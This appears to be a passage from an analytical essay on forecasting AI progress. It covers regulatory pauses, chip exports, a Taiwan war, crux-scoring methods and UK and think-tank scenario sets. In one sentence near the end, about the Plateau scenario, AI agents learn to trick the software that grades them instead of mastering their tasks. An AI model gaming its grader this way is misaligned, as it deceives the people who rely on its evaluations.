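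Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable, a tenfold cut for a company that now uses half its compute for this. The modified AI Futures Model discussed earlier suggests that such a cut makes progress about six times slower while AI is taking over AI research, so a year of it would delay progress by about 10 months.

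A limit on the share of compute that a company can use for research gets weaker as its total compute grows. Suppose a company has to reduce research from 50% of its compute to 20%, the share that Kokotajlo suggested to Rodriguez and Cox. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after eight months. It then keeps growing as fast as it would have without the limit, but eight months behind. Regulators who wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening the limit.

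AI Futures Project also considers restricting companies to models that are at least nine months old for AI research. In the three-input model for AC, AI's contribution to coding speed doubles every five months, so a nine-month-old model contributes about 3.5 times less than a new one. The restriction would reduce an uplift of 2 to 1.3 and an uplift of 20 to 6.5, so it would matter more later, when uplift is higher.

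The longest delay comes from the AI Futures Project. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China make a verifiable deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this delay but doesn't predict it. Kokotajlo's team gave a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it would happen. Lawfare has since reported that Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, so anyone quoting that range should give its date, July 2026.

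The ten-year delay also doesn't apply to every milestone. The scenario allows a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the mid-2030s and pauses development at that level. In the interview with Kokotajlo, the hypothetical president chooses Plan A in 2028 or 2029. His median forecast for AC, as of August, was earlier than that, in November 2027, so Plan A might not delay AC at all.

A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that it leaves its political assumptions unstated and omits a US government takeover of the AI companies. This is a fair objection for forecasters too, because a takeover could lead to a slowdown or a government crash programme.

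A pause can also delay a milestone by less time than it lasts. Suppose a milestone is a year away and needs only more software progress, and research compute triples every year, even during a 12-month pause. If software progress depends on compute as in Ryan Greenblatt's equation, the remaining year of work takes about eight months after the pause, so the milestone is eight months late. Kokotajlo worries that after a longer pause, if an agreement collapsed after several years, companies might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when it began. He would therefore like the data centres built since the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses.

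### Chips for China and rivalry

American companies will probably build the first AC, so restrictions on selling chips to China have little direct effect on when it arrives. They have more effect on how long the US could pause before China caught up. If more chips cut China's catch-up time from 12 months to 6, that pause would be half as long.

The US lead over China in AI depends on more than chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind in hardware. China may be that far behind in hardware, but its models are only 4 to 8 months behind, which would mean efficient methods and copying make up for much of the shortage. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4o with a fraction of the training compute. Tighter chip controls might therefore add little to the US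 lead unless American companies also protect their models and methods.

US policy on chip exports could loosen or tighten. A rule in January 2026 made it easier to license exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200, as Lawfare explains. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress dropped it from a defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress oversight of exports. *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*, from Rep. Ami Bera's office, describes a stricter bill that would require both Congress and the executive branch to approve any sale of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China.

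Rivalry can also make governments less willing to slow down. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape how the world uses it, and that democracies should therefore stay ahead. A politician who accepts this argument will probably prefer a short pause or none. But if a forecast already assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, rivalry can do little to speed it up, so it is better to account for rivalry by making a slowdown less likely or shorter. Rivalry could still speed up progress by bringing in government money if private investment runs short near the end of the decade.

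### A war over Taiwan

The Centre for Future Generations cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2035. The estimate probably dates from 2025. If the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 3.5% a year, or 7% for 2027 and 2028 together. A blockade could also cut off the supply of chips, so the chance of losing that supply is probably higher.

Companies could still use the chips they already have during a war, but suppose their compute stopped growing. If algorithms then improved half as fast, as Forethought assumes, effective compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 12-fold, which is 22% of the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. Three years at that pace would delay progress by about 28 months. The delay would be shorter if factories elsewhere filled part of the gap. TSMC has said that 30% of its most advanced production will be in Arizona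 once its factories there are running.

### Put the routes into one forecast

One way to combine these routes is to estimate how many months of normal progress each would remove before the forecast date. In August, Brendan Halstead gave AC a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2029, assuming no slowdown. If the probability rises linearly between those dates, it increases by about 1.7 percentage points a month, so losing ten months of progress would reduce the chance by January 2029 from 50% to about 33%.

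| Route | Probability | Months of progress lost | Chance of AC by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on development and no war | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| US limit from April 2027 to April 2028 | 18% | 10 | 33% |
| International halt from January 2028 | 5% | 12 | 30% |
| War over Taiwan from January 2028 | 7% | 9 | 34% |

The weighted total is 45%. The 7% comes from the Taiwan estimate above, and the 18% and 5% are guesses. The table treats the routes as mutually exclusive and leaves out the link between fast progress and slowdowns, so 45% is probably a little too high.

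### How well can forecasters predict politics?

Some AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting technology. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this tells us little about how well they forecast politics. Extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs worked well for AI capabilities, but it can't predict how the public will react to an accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks such questions increasingly determine how AI will go.

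Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The table uses Nardo's judgements, which draw partly on Kokotajlo's own review.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then work as agents and in teams | Right |
| By 2023, revenue is high enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
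| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
| AI propaganda surges | Happened, but less than predicted |
| The internet splits into ideological blocs | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalized feeds sort people into bubbles | Didn't happen as predicted |
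| AI persuasion changes people's political views | "Probably just wrong", according to Kokotajlo |

The pattern fits Nardo's argument, but Nardo selected these nine predictions, all from one person's work. One of the successes is about revenue and another is partly about how companies behave, so the successes aren't purely technical. More importantly, the failures concern AI's effects on media and public opinion, so they provide little evidence about whether Kokotajlo could have predicted what governments would do about AI.

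A more relevant forecast, *AI 2027*, predicted that China would centralize its AI companies and compute by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* does credit *AI 2027* with foreseeing "something like the fight over Fable", Anthropic's model. These two predictions are too little evidence to measure anyone's skill at predicting AI policy.

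Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Kokotajlo expected AI to change society faster than it did, but recent politics has moved faster than many people expected. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been far outside the range of acceptable policy a year earlier. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past mistakes just by assuming that politics will always be slow.

Nardo also points out that *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future five years ahead, while *AI 2027* looked only two years ahead and still gave broad distributions and two possible endings. Nardo takes this as a sign that the future is getting harder to predict, but it could just as easily mean the forecasters have become better at stating their uncertainty.

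Nardo's advice still seems right for the political inputs, which should have much wider ranges than most technical ones. The table for AC uses an 18% chance of a US limit. Changing that to 5% gives a total of 47%, and changing it to 50% gives 40%, with the first row adjusted to match. Replacing Halstead's technical forecast with Kokotajlo's raises the first row from 50% to about 69%, so the technical disagreement matters more for this milestone. Political choices could easily matter more for superintelligence, because an international agreement might begin before it arrives and last for years.

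## Find the questions on which forecasters disagree

Halstead and Kokotajlo use the same model but disagree because they put different judgements into it. Many other forecasters don't use a model. The only way to find out which uncertainties drive their forecasts is to ask them, and what one learns depends a lot on how one asks.

### What if there had been half as much?

The simplest approach is to ask experts how much each driver matters. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much less AI progress there would have been if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. They asked about five inputs: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

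Respondents thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most to AI progress, and researcher effort and algorithms least. The differences were fairly small, though, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey, and each saw a random selection of the questions.

Computing may have ranked first partly, or even entirely, because the wording made the imagined cut to computing deeper. For computing, "half" meant that costs fell half as far on a logarithmic scale. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a dollar buys about 14 times as much computing after ten years. Halving that growth on a logarithmic scale gives the square root of 14, or about 3.7 times. Respondents therefore had to imagine ending the decade with about a quarter of the actual computing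 per dollar, but half of the actual funding.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers, who find better algorithms, so it isn't clear whether someone imagining half the funding should also imagine half the researchers and half the algorithmic progress. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% for funding means that half the money would have produced no progress in ten years.

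Even perfect answers would describe a decade that ended before AI did much AI research, and they wouldn't show how hard each driver is to predict.

A different question can produce a different ranking. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers about their own work, more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Both results could be right, because a team can be short of skilled people while the whole field depends on cheaper chips.

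### Score a question by its expected shift

A better approach is to ask forecasters about a specific future event and how knowing the outcome would change their forecast. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's prediction or narrow a disagreement.

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 48% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. One possible crux is whether Anthropic's AI progress in mid-2027 will be no faster than it was in October 2026. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of "yes", which would lower the forecast to 20%. A "no" would raise it to 60%. The *expected shift* is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

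$$0.3 \times |20 - 48| + 0.7 \times |60 - 48| = 16.8 \text{ points}$$

Another question is whether the US and China will agree by mid-2027 to halt advanced AI development. The forecaster gives this a 5% chance, and an agreement would cut the forecast to 5%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic's progress no faster by mid-2027? | 30% | 20% | 60% | 17 points |
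| Do the US and China agree to a halt? | 5% | 5% | 50% | 4 points |

An agreement would change the forecast by 43 points, much more than either answer about Anthropic would. But there is a 95% chance that no agreement will happen, which would change the forecast by only about two points because the forecaster already expects it.

The forecaster isn't free to choose the "no" column. The two conditional forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the current forecast: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%. This makes the two halves of the expected shift equal, so there is a shortcut:

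$$\text{expected shift} = 2 \times \text{chance of "yes"} \times \text{change if "yes"}$$

For this forecaster, a question with a 5% chance of "yes" can never score above 5.2 points, even if "yes" made SAR certain.

A forecaster can also use these numbers to calculate the Sobol index, which was used earlier to rank a model's inputs. Learning about Anthropic's pace would remove 13% of the forecast's variance, and learning about the agreement would remove 4%. The index squares the changes in the forecast, which gives large changes more weight, but the two questions stay in the same order. A forecaster can therefore compare a person's judgement with an input to a computer model, as long as both concern the same forecast.

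### When an unlikely event still deserves attention

The expected shift measures how much a forecaster would learn, which can be very different from how much somebody would lose. An investor in data centres might lose most of their money if the US and China agreed to a halt, so protection against that could be worth buying, even though watching the negotiations would rarely change the forecast.

Small yearly chances also add up. If an agreement has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is about 40%. A question that hardly matters to a forecast for 2028 could therefore be among the most important for a forecast for the late 2030s.

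The forecaster's 5% estimate might also be wrong, so if a well-informed colleague says 40%, the forecaster should find out why before dropping the question. Conversely, a question with an excellent score can be useless because the answer arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) uses interviews to find out what would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That isn't a forecast of AI progress, but the same procedure would work for forecasting when AI will reach a milestone.

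1. **Interview.** The researchers talked to 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving a probability of extinction, each person named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Most interviews traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, which gives the tree its branches. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.
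2. **Rewrite.** They turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria for "yes" and "no".
3. **Score.** Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of "yes" for each question and how each answer would change their forecast of extinction.

The score, called *value of information*, uses the same logic as the expected shift. McCaslin and colleagues express it as a percentage of the maximum, roughly the share of the uncertainty that a question's answer would remove. They compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows some of the highest scores from each source.

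| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Restrictions on compute | Platforms | 0.13% |

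Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

This is good evidence that popular questions are often poor cruxes, which makes sense because people pick them for being interesting in themselves. It is weaker evidence for the exact ranking, because only eight people scored the questions, and they took a minute or less for each judgement about very small probabilities of events decades away. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

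The superforecasters cared most about concrete harm from AI, while the experts also gave a lot of weight to whether researchers had aligned AI with human aims. But nearly all the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or prior opinion explains the difference.

The method also took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, which a small team could manage. Once the answers start to arrive in 2030, they also want to check whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

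### Why worried and sceptical forecasters stayed apart

Forecasters don't always know how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, forecasts of when machines would do every task better than people varied very widely, but only 10% of the 671 researchers asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people to try to find the source of one such disagreement. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The researchers scored each question by how much it would change each group's forecast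 and how much of the gap between the groups it would close.

Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, or 5%.

Arithmetic helps explain why good cruxes of this kind are so rare. One forecaster might give SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another might give it 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

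| | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question A** | | | |
| Optimist about speed | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Sceptic | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| **Question B** | | | |
| Optimist about speed | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Question A has large expected shifts for both forecasters, 20 and 15 points. But on average it would leave them 40 points apart, as they were at the start, with a gap of 45 points after a "yes" and 35 after a "no". Question B would reduce the gap to 10 points, whatever the answer.

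Question B works because the two forecasters expect different answers. If two consistent forecasters give the same chance of "yes" to a question, its answer cannot reduce the gap between them on average. So anyone trying to find the source of a disagreement should first look for near-term events to which the two sides give different odds. There may be no such events if both sides expect much the same from the next few years and disagree only about what comes later. That seems to be a large part of what happened here, as the Forecasting Research Institute attributed much of the remaining disagreement to different expectations about the longer run and to broader differences in worldview.

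The groups were much closer on the wider question of whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. They apparently disagreed less about whether AI is dangerous than about how soon it could do harm and how severe that harm could be.

Disagreements about AI progress may be easier to work with, because more of the relevant events would happen soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that progress in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR also asked both groups what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical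 results on AI's research ability. The groups are too small for the 12-point difference to mean much by itself, but it is the right kind of difference to look for. METR has since estimated a twofold speedup at Anthropic, which is directly relevant to this disagreement, although it concerns one company and a different measure.

### What the expert panel adds

The institute also runs LEAP, the panel that produced the 2050 median for AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

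When a forecaster uses experts to set a range, its width should reflect both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. If each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of ten years and the experts' central estimates also have a standard deviation of ten years, the variances add, so the combined standard deviation is about 14 years. A forecaster who interviews a single expert, or who plots the central estimates and ignores the ranges, will get only ten years.

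The experts' median of 2050 comes from a survey in April and May 2026, and it applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Combining the two numbers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057, though combining medians from many people is only approximate. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

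The same survey shows that people react differently to the same news. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. It asked again nine months later. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much. The average expert's forecast rose by only 0.2. Forecasters who write down in advance what each result would mean for their forecast can later check whether they followed their own rule, and two people who do this can see where they read the evidence differently.

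LEAP asked its panel of experts what percentage of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, but an early report wrongly presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" even though they gave that scenario no chance. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

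### Can AI supply the conditional forecasts?

Scoring 75 questions took eight skilled people, and a thorough search for cruxes might involve thousands of questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but AI could make the search much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialized systems from start-ups, and general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

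A crux requires a conditional forecast, though, and about a year ago the institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because it didn't fully understand conditionals. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expect results from a new benchmark in a few months.

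In the meantime, the weighted-average rule provides a quick test. Forecasters can ask the AI, in separate conversations, for its current forecast, the chance of a "yes", and its forecast after each answer. If it gives 48% now, 40% after a "yes" and 45% after a "no", the forecasts are inconsistent, because an average of the last two can't be higher than both. Forecasts that pass the test are consistent but could still all be wrong.

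Some users want to know what an event would cause, which is a harder question. In the example of 100 possible futures, governments mostly slow AI down when it is progressing fast. The milestone arrives in time in 30% of the futures with a slowdown and 47% of those without one, a difference of 17 points. But the chance would be 60% if no future had a slowdown and 20% if every future had one, a difference of 40 points. The conditional forecasts understate the effect by more than half because slowdowns are concentrated in the futures where AI was advancing fastest. These forecasts are right for someone updating a prediction after hearing that a slowdown has begun, but a government deciding whether to impose one needs the 40-point estimate.

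AI might eventually estimate such effects by forecasting the outcome under every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. These estimates are hard to check because nobody can rerun history with one factor changed. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

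AI forecasters, like human ones, have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a further reason for caution when using them on cruxes about it. For now, AI seems most useful for proposing questions and estimating how likely each is to be answered "yes". Forecasters who disagree should still say for themselves how much each answer would change their forecasts.

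## Build scenarios from the critical uncertainties

Some plans have to be made before forecasters settle their cruxes. A government that wants a team ready to test an Automated Coder (AC) has to start hiring before anyone knows when an AC will exist. It can write several *scenarios*, which are internally consistent accounts of possible futures, and check how well its plan would work in each. A scenario isn't a prediction, and it can be useful even if it never happens.

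1. **List the drivers.** Include some that most of the group thinks unlikely to matter.
2. **Rate them.** Score each driver from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty, and keep those that score high on both. An important driver that people understand well goes into the background of every scenario.
3. **Define the axes.** Give each critical uncertainty two ends and a date. "Compute grows fourfold a year until 2030" is usable, but "plenty of compute" is not.
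4. **Remove impossible combinations.**
5. **Choose a few futures.** Three to six is usually enough. They should differ in ways that would change the plan.
6. **Write them up.** Start from today and explain how each event leads to the next. Gaps in the logic often appear only at this stage.
7. **Test the plan.** Note where it fails and which changes would help in more than one scenario.

### From two axes to fifteen million combinations

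The simplest method uses two critical uncertainties. Combining the two extremes of each gives a two-by-two matrix of four futures, such as this one for the years to 2030.

| | Compute keeps growing fourfold a year | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI speeds up research more each year** | Very fast progress, with little time to react | Progress depends on whether better algorithms can make up for missing hardware |
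| **AI's help with research levels off** | Steady progress, set largely by the supply of chips and power | Slow progress, with many milestones slipping into the 2030s |

People can remember four futures and think each one through without a computer. But this matrix leaves out a war over Taiwan and a legal limit on AI research. A matrix also works badly when its two axes are closely linked. If one axis were war over Taiwan and the other compute growth, the corner with a war and fast growth would be nearly impossible.

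A longer list of drivers soon produces too many futures to think through. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, puts the limit for reasoning by hand at about four to six drivers. It describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield in which the drivers had 486 possible combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly judged the drivers one at a time, not in combination, which can hide how they interact. For example, early AGI might be worse than late AGI if making AI safe is hard, but better if it is easy.

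With *morphological analysis*, planners can handle more drivers by checking pairs of outcomes. They list the possible outcomes of each driver, compare each outcome with every outcome of the other drivers, and delete any future that contains a contradictory pair. This saves a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of futures. Nine yes-or-no drivers make 512 futures but only 144 pairs. In a study by Kilian and colleagues that Convergence Analysis also describes, 14 drivers had 47 possible outcomes in total, which make more than 15 million futures but only about a thousand pairs.

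Kilian and colleagues used a survey of experts to work out which outcomes go together, and used a computer to reduce the 15 million futures to four. Convergence Analysis points out that these four describe clusters of expert opinion, so they are only as reliable as the experts' judgment.

### A small consistency table

This example uses four drivers with two outcomes each, from 2028 to 2030. "Fast" compute means fourfold growth a year, and an "enforced limit" stops companies from using AI to keep speeding up their research.

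| | No war over Taiwan | War | Fast compute | Slow compute | AI's help levels off | AI's help keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast compute** | Yes | No | | | | |
| **Slow compute** | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| **AI's help levels off** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| **AI's help keeps rising** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | | |
| **No limit on research** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
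| **Enforced limit** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Four yes-or-no drivers make 16 possible futures. Four of these combine a war with fast compute growth, and four combine an enforced limit with AI's help continuing to rise. One future is in both groups, so removing both groups leaves nine.

The pair is doubtful because in Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI can't keep speeding up its own progress without more hardware, while Davidson thinks it might, at least for a time. Deleting this one pair would remove two of the nine futures, the ones in which better algorithms keep progress fast despite a chip shortage. A planner who is counting on a chip shortage for extra time especially needs to consider those two. It is safer to delete only pairs whose outcomes contradict each other by definition or that almost nobody would defend.

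From the nine, a planner might choose these four:

- Compute grows fast, AI's help keeps rising, and there is no war or limit.
- Compute grows fast, but an enforced limit holds back research.
- A war cuts off chips and AI's help levels off.
- Compute grows slowly without a war, but AI's help keeps rising anyway.

The first and last scenarios differ in only one driver, which would normally be a reason to drop one, but here that difference could determine whether the plan works.

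### Two rounds of British scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) followed this procedure quickly so that the results could inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The office sorted 27 uncertainties into five groups: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how much people use it, and the state of international relations.

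Each of the five uncertainties had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office admitted that this was "an unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to limit the number of combinations. Checking the outcomes against each other left 13, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The office then restored the detail by writing full narratives and scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis. The experts weren't voting for the most likely futures, so a scenario's selection is little evidence of its probability.

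For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the method but rewrote the scenarios, using six uncertainties. The scores below come from the narratives. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.)

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
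| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, companies lack compute and good data for specialised work, and current model designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the chip supply.

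Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same level of AI capability. In both, AI automates much of AI research, but shortages of compute and good data reduce the gains. The scenarios differ partly in how much compute is available for *using* AI. In Augmented Growth, power grids and data centres can't keep up with demand, so organisations have to choose where to use AI, which helps keep people in their jobs. In Transformation Economy, more energy, more compute and better algorithms make AI much cheaper to run, and it replaces workers on a large scale.

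In the Take-Off scenario, AI automates its own research and progress accelerates sharply. Companies spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record their screens while doing tasks that are still hard for AI.

Conflict slows AI in Open Frontier by cutting off chips, but in Take-Off an arms race makes governments adopt AI faster and neglect safety. Because conflict can either slow AI or speed it up, it is a poor axis for a forecast of AI progress. A forecaster should instead use two axes, one for whether chips remain available and another for whether governments are in an arms race.

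The five scenarios also use only three levels of capability, so they contain only three views of AI progress. They leave out one of the drivers that matter most to forecasters, because in every scenario regulation and public opposition fail to stop AI from developing as described. The office also sensibly excludes new British policies so that officials can test their own ideas, but anyone who uses the scenarios for a forecast has to add government limits.

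### What changed between the editions, and what has changed since

Some of the 2026 revisions corrected inconsistencies. In the earlier edition, AI disrupted the workforce even though AI use scored only 3. The Government Office for Science raised the score to 5 because AI can't replace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. It also separated job losses from adoption, since a society can use AI everywhere and still have plenty of work for people. It moved limits on inputs such as compute from the access axis to the capability axis, which they affect more directly.

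Other revisions changed the range of futures. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. It merged two overlapping scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off and used the free place for Augmented Growth, the most hopeful of the five. The earlier edition had deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. "AI 'Wild West'", now called Open Frontier, went from 3 to 1 for capability so that it would represent a slowdown. (The scores are relative to the AI of the time, so a 1 in the new edition still means AI far better than that of June 2026.)

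Six months later, both ends of the capability range already look too slow. In the slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, at least on tidy problems and at a 50% success rate. In Take-Off, the fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. That is close to the definition of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. An extreme scenario is meant to stretch people's thinking, and this one is slower than some forecasters' central expectation, though those forecasters may well be too bullish. A team using the set now should add a version of Take-Off that begins in 2027.

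Britain's health department provides an example of how to test a plan. It chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and asked how each would affect the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to find out whether the scenarios were believable and what they left out.

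Dropping the two low-capability scenarios made sense for a department that wanted to know how to use advanced AI. But it also removed the futures in which a large commitment to AI would be most likely to go wrong. In Slow Burn, the AI market falls in 2028, many start-ups collapse, and public opposition deters some health services from using AI. A department that had signed long contracts with those start-ups would want to know how it would cope.

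### The Centre for Future Generations and single stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, mainly for policymakers. It started with 25 parameters and kept nine, choosing ones that would affect major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast.

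This second test removed several drivers that are central to forecasting AI progress. The centre classed chip supply, the shortage of training data, a global economic crisis and a disruption in Taiwan as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effects on other parameters. A policymaker may only need to know that AI has automated research, but a forecaster wants to know what would speed that up or delay it, and so might choose almost the opposite list.

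The centre discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or not useful. It ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't see AI as important enough. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all combinations, here 128 of 512, so a mistake could discard many scenarios worth keeping. The centre seems too confident in this exclusion, since governments could start racing if they merely expect AI to automate research soon.

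To focus on misuse, it also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, though it described these as not unlikely. That is reasonable for planning, but it means that counting the remaining scenarios can't show how dangerous open models are.

Exact definitions matter at this stage. The centre ruled out scenarios in which one company is a year ahead of all rivals but the US has only a "narrow" lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Its list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the company's lead. But when it explains the exclusion, it describes the narrow lead as at least a year, so the two leads are compatible.

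The Centre for Future Generations ended up with about ten storylines, which *The future of AI* presents as five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them on two axes, the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and control of advanced AI (one actor or many). A two-by-two layout can therefore be a good way to present scenarios even when the analysis used more than two drivers.

Compute growth explains only part of the difference between the scenarios. The compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario, Plateau, and 3.5-fold in the fastest, Take-off. Over five years, those rates would multiply it by 98 and 525, although the Centre for Future Generations assumes that growth slows over time, most sharply in Plateau. Companies in Plateau also get less from their compute because they have used up the good text on the internet, synthetic data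 works badly, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks.

In that story, progress has levelled off by late 2026. In reality it was speeding up, so this version of a plateau is out of date, though a later slowdown is still possible. Putting dates in a scenario lets readers notice this.

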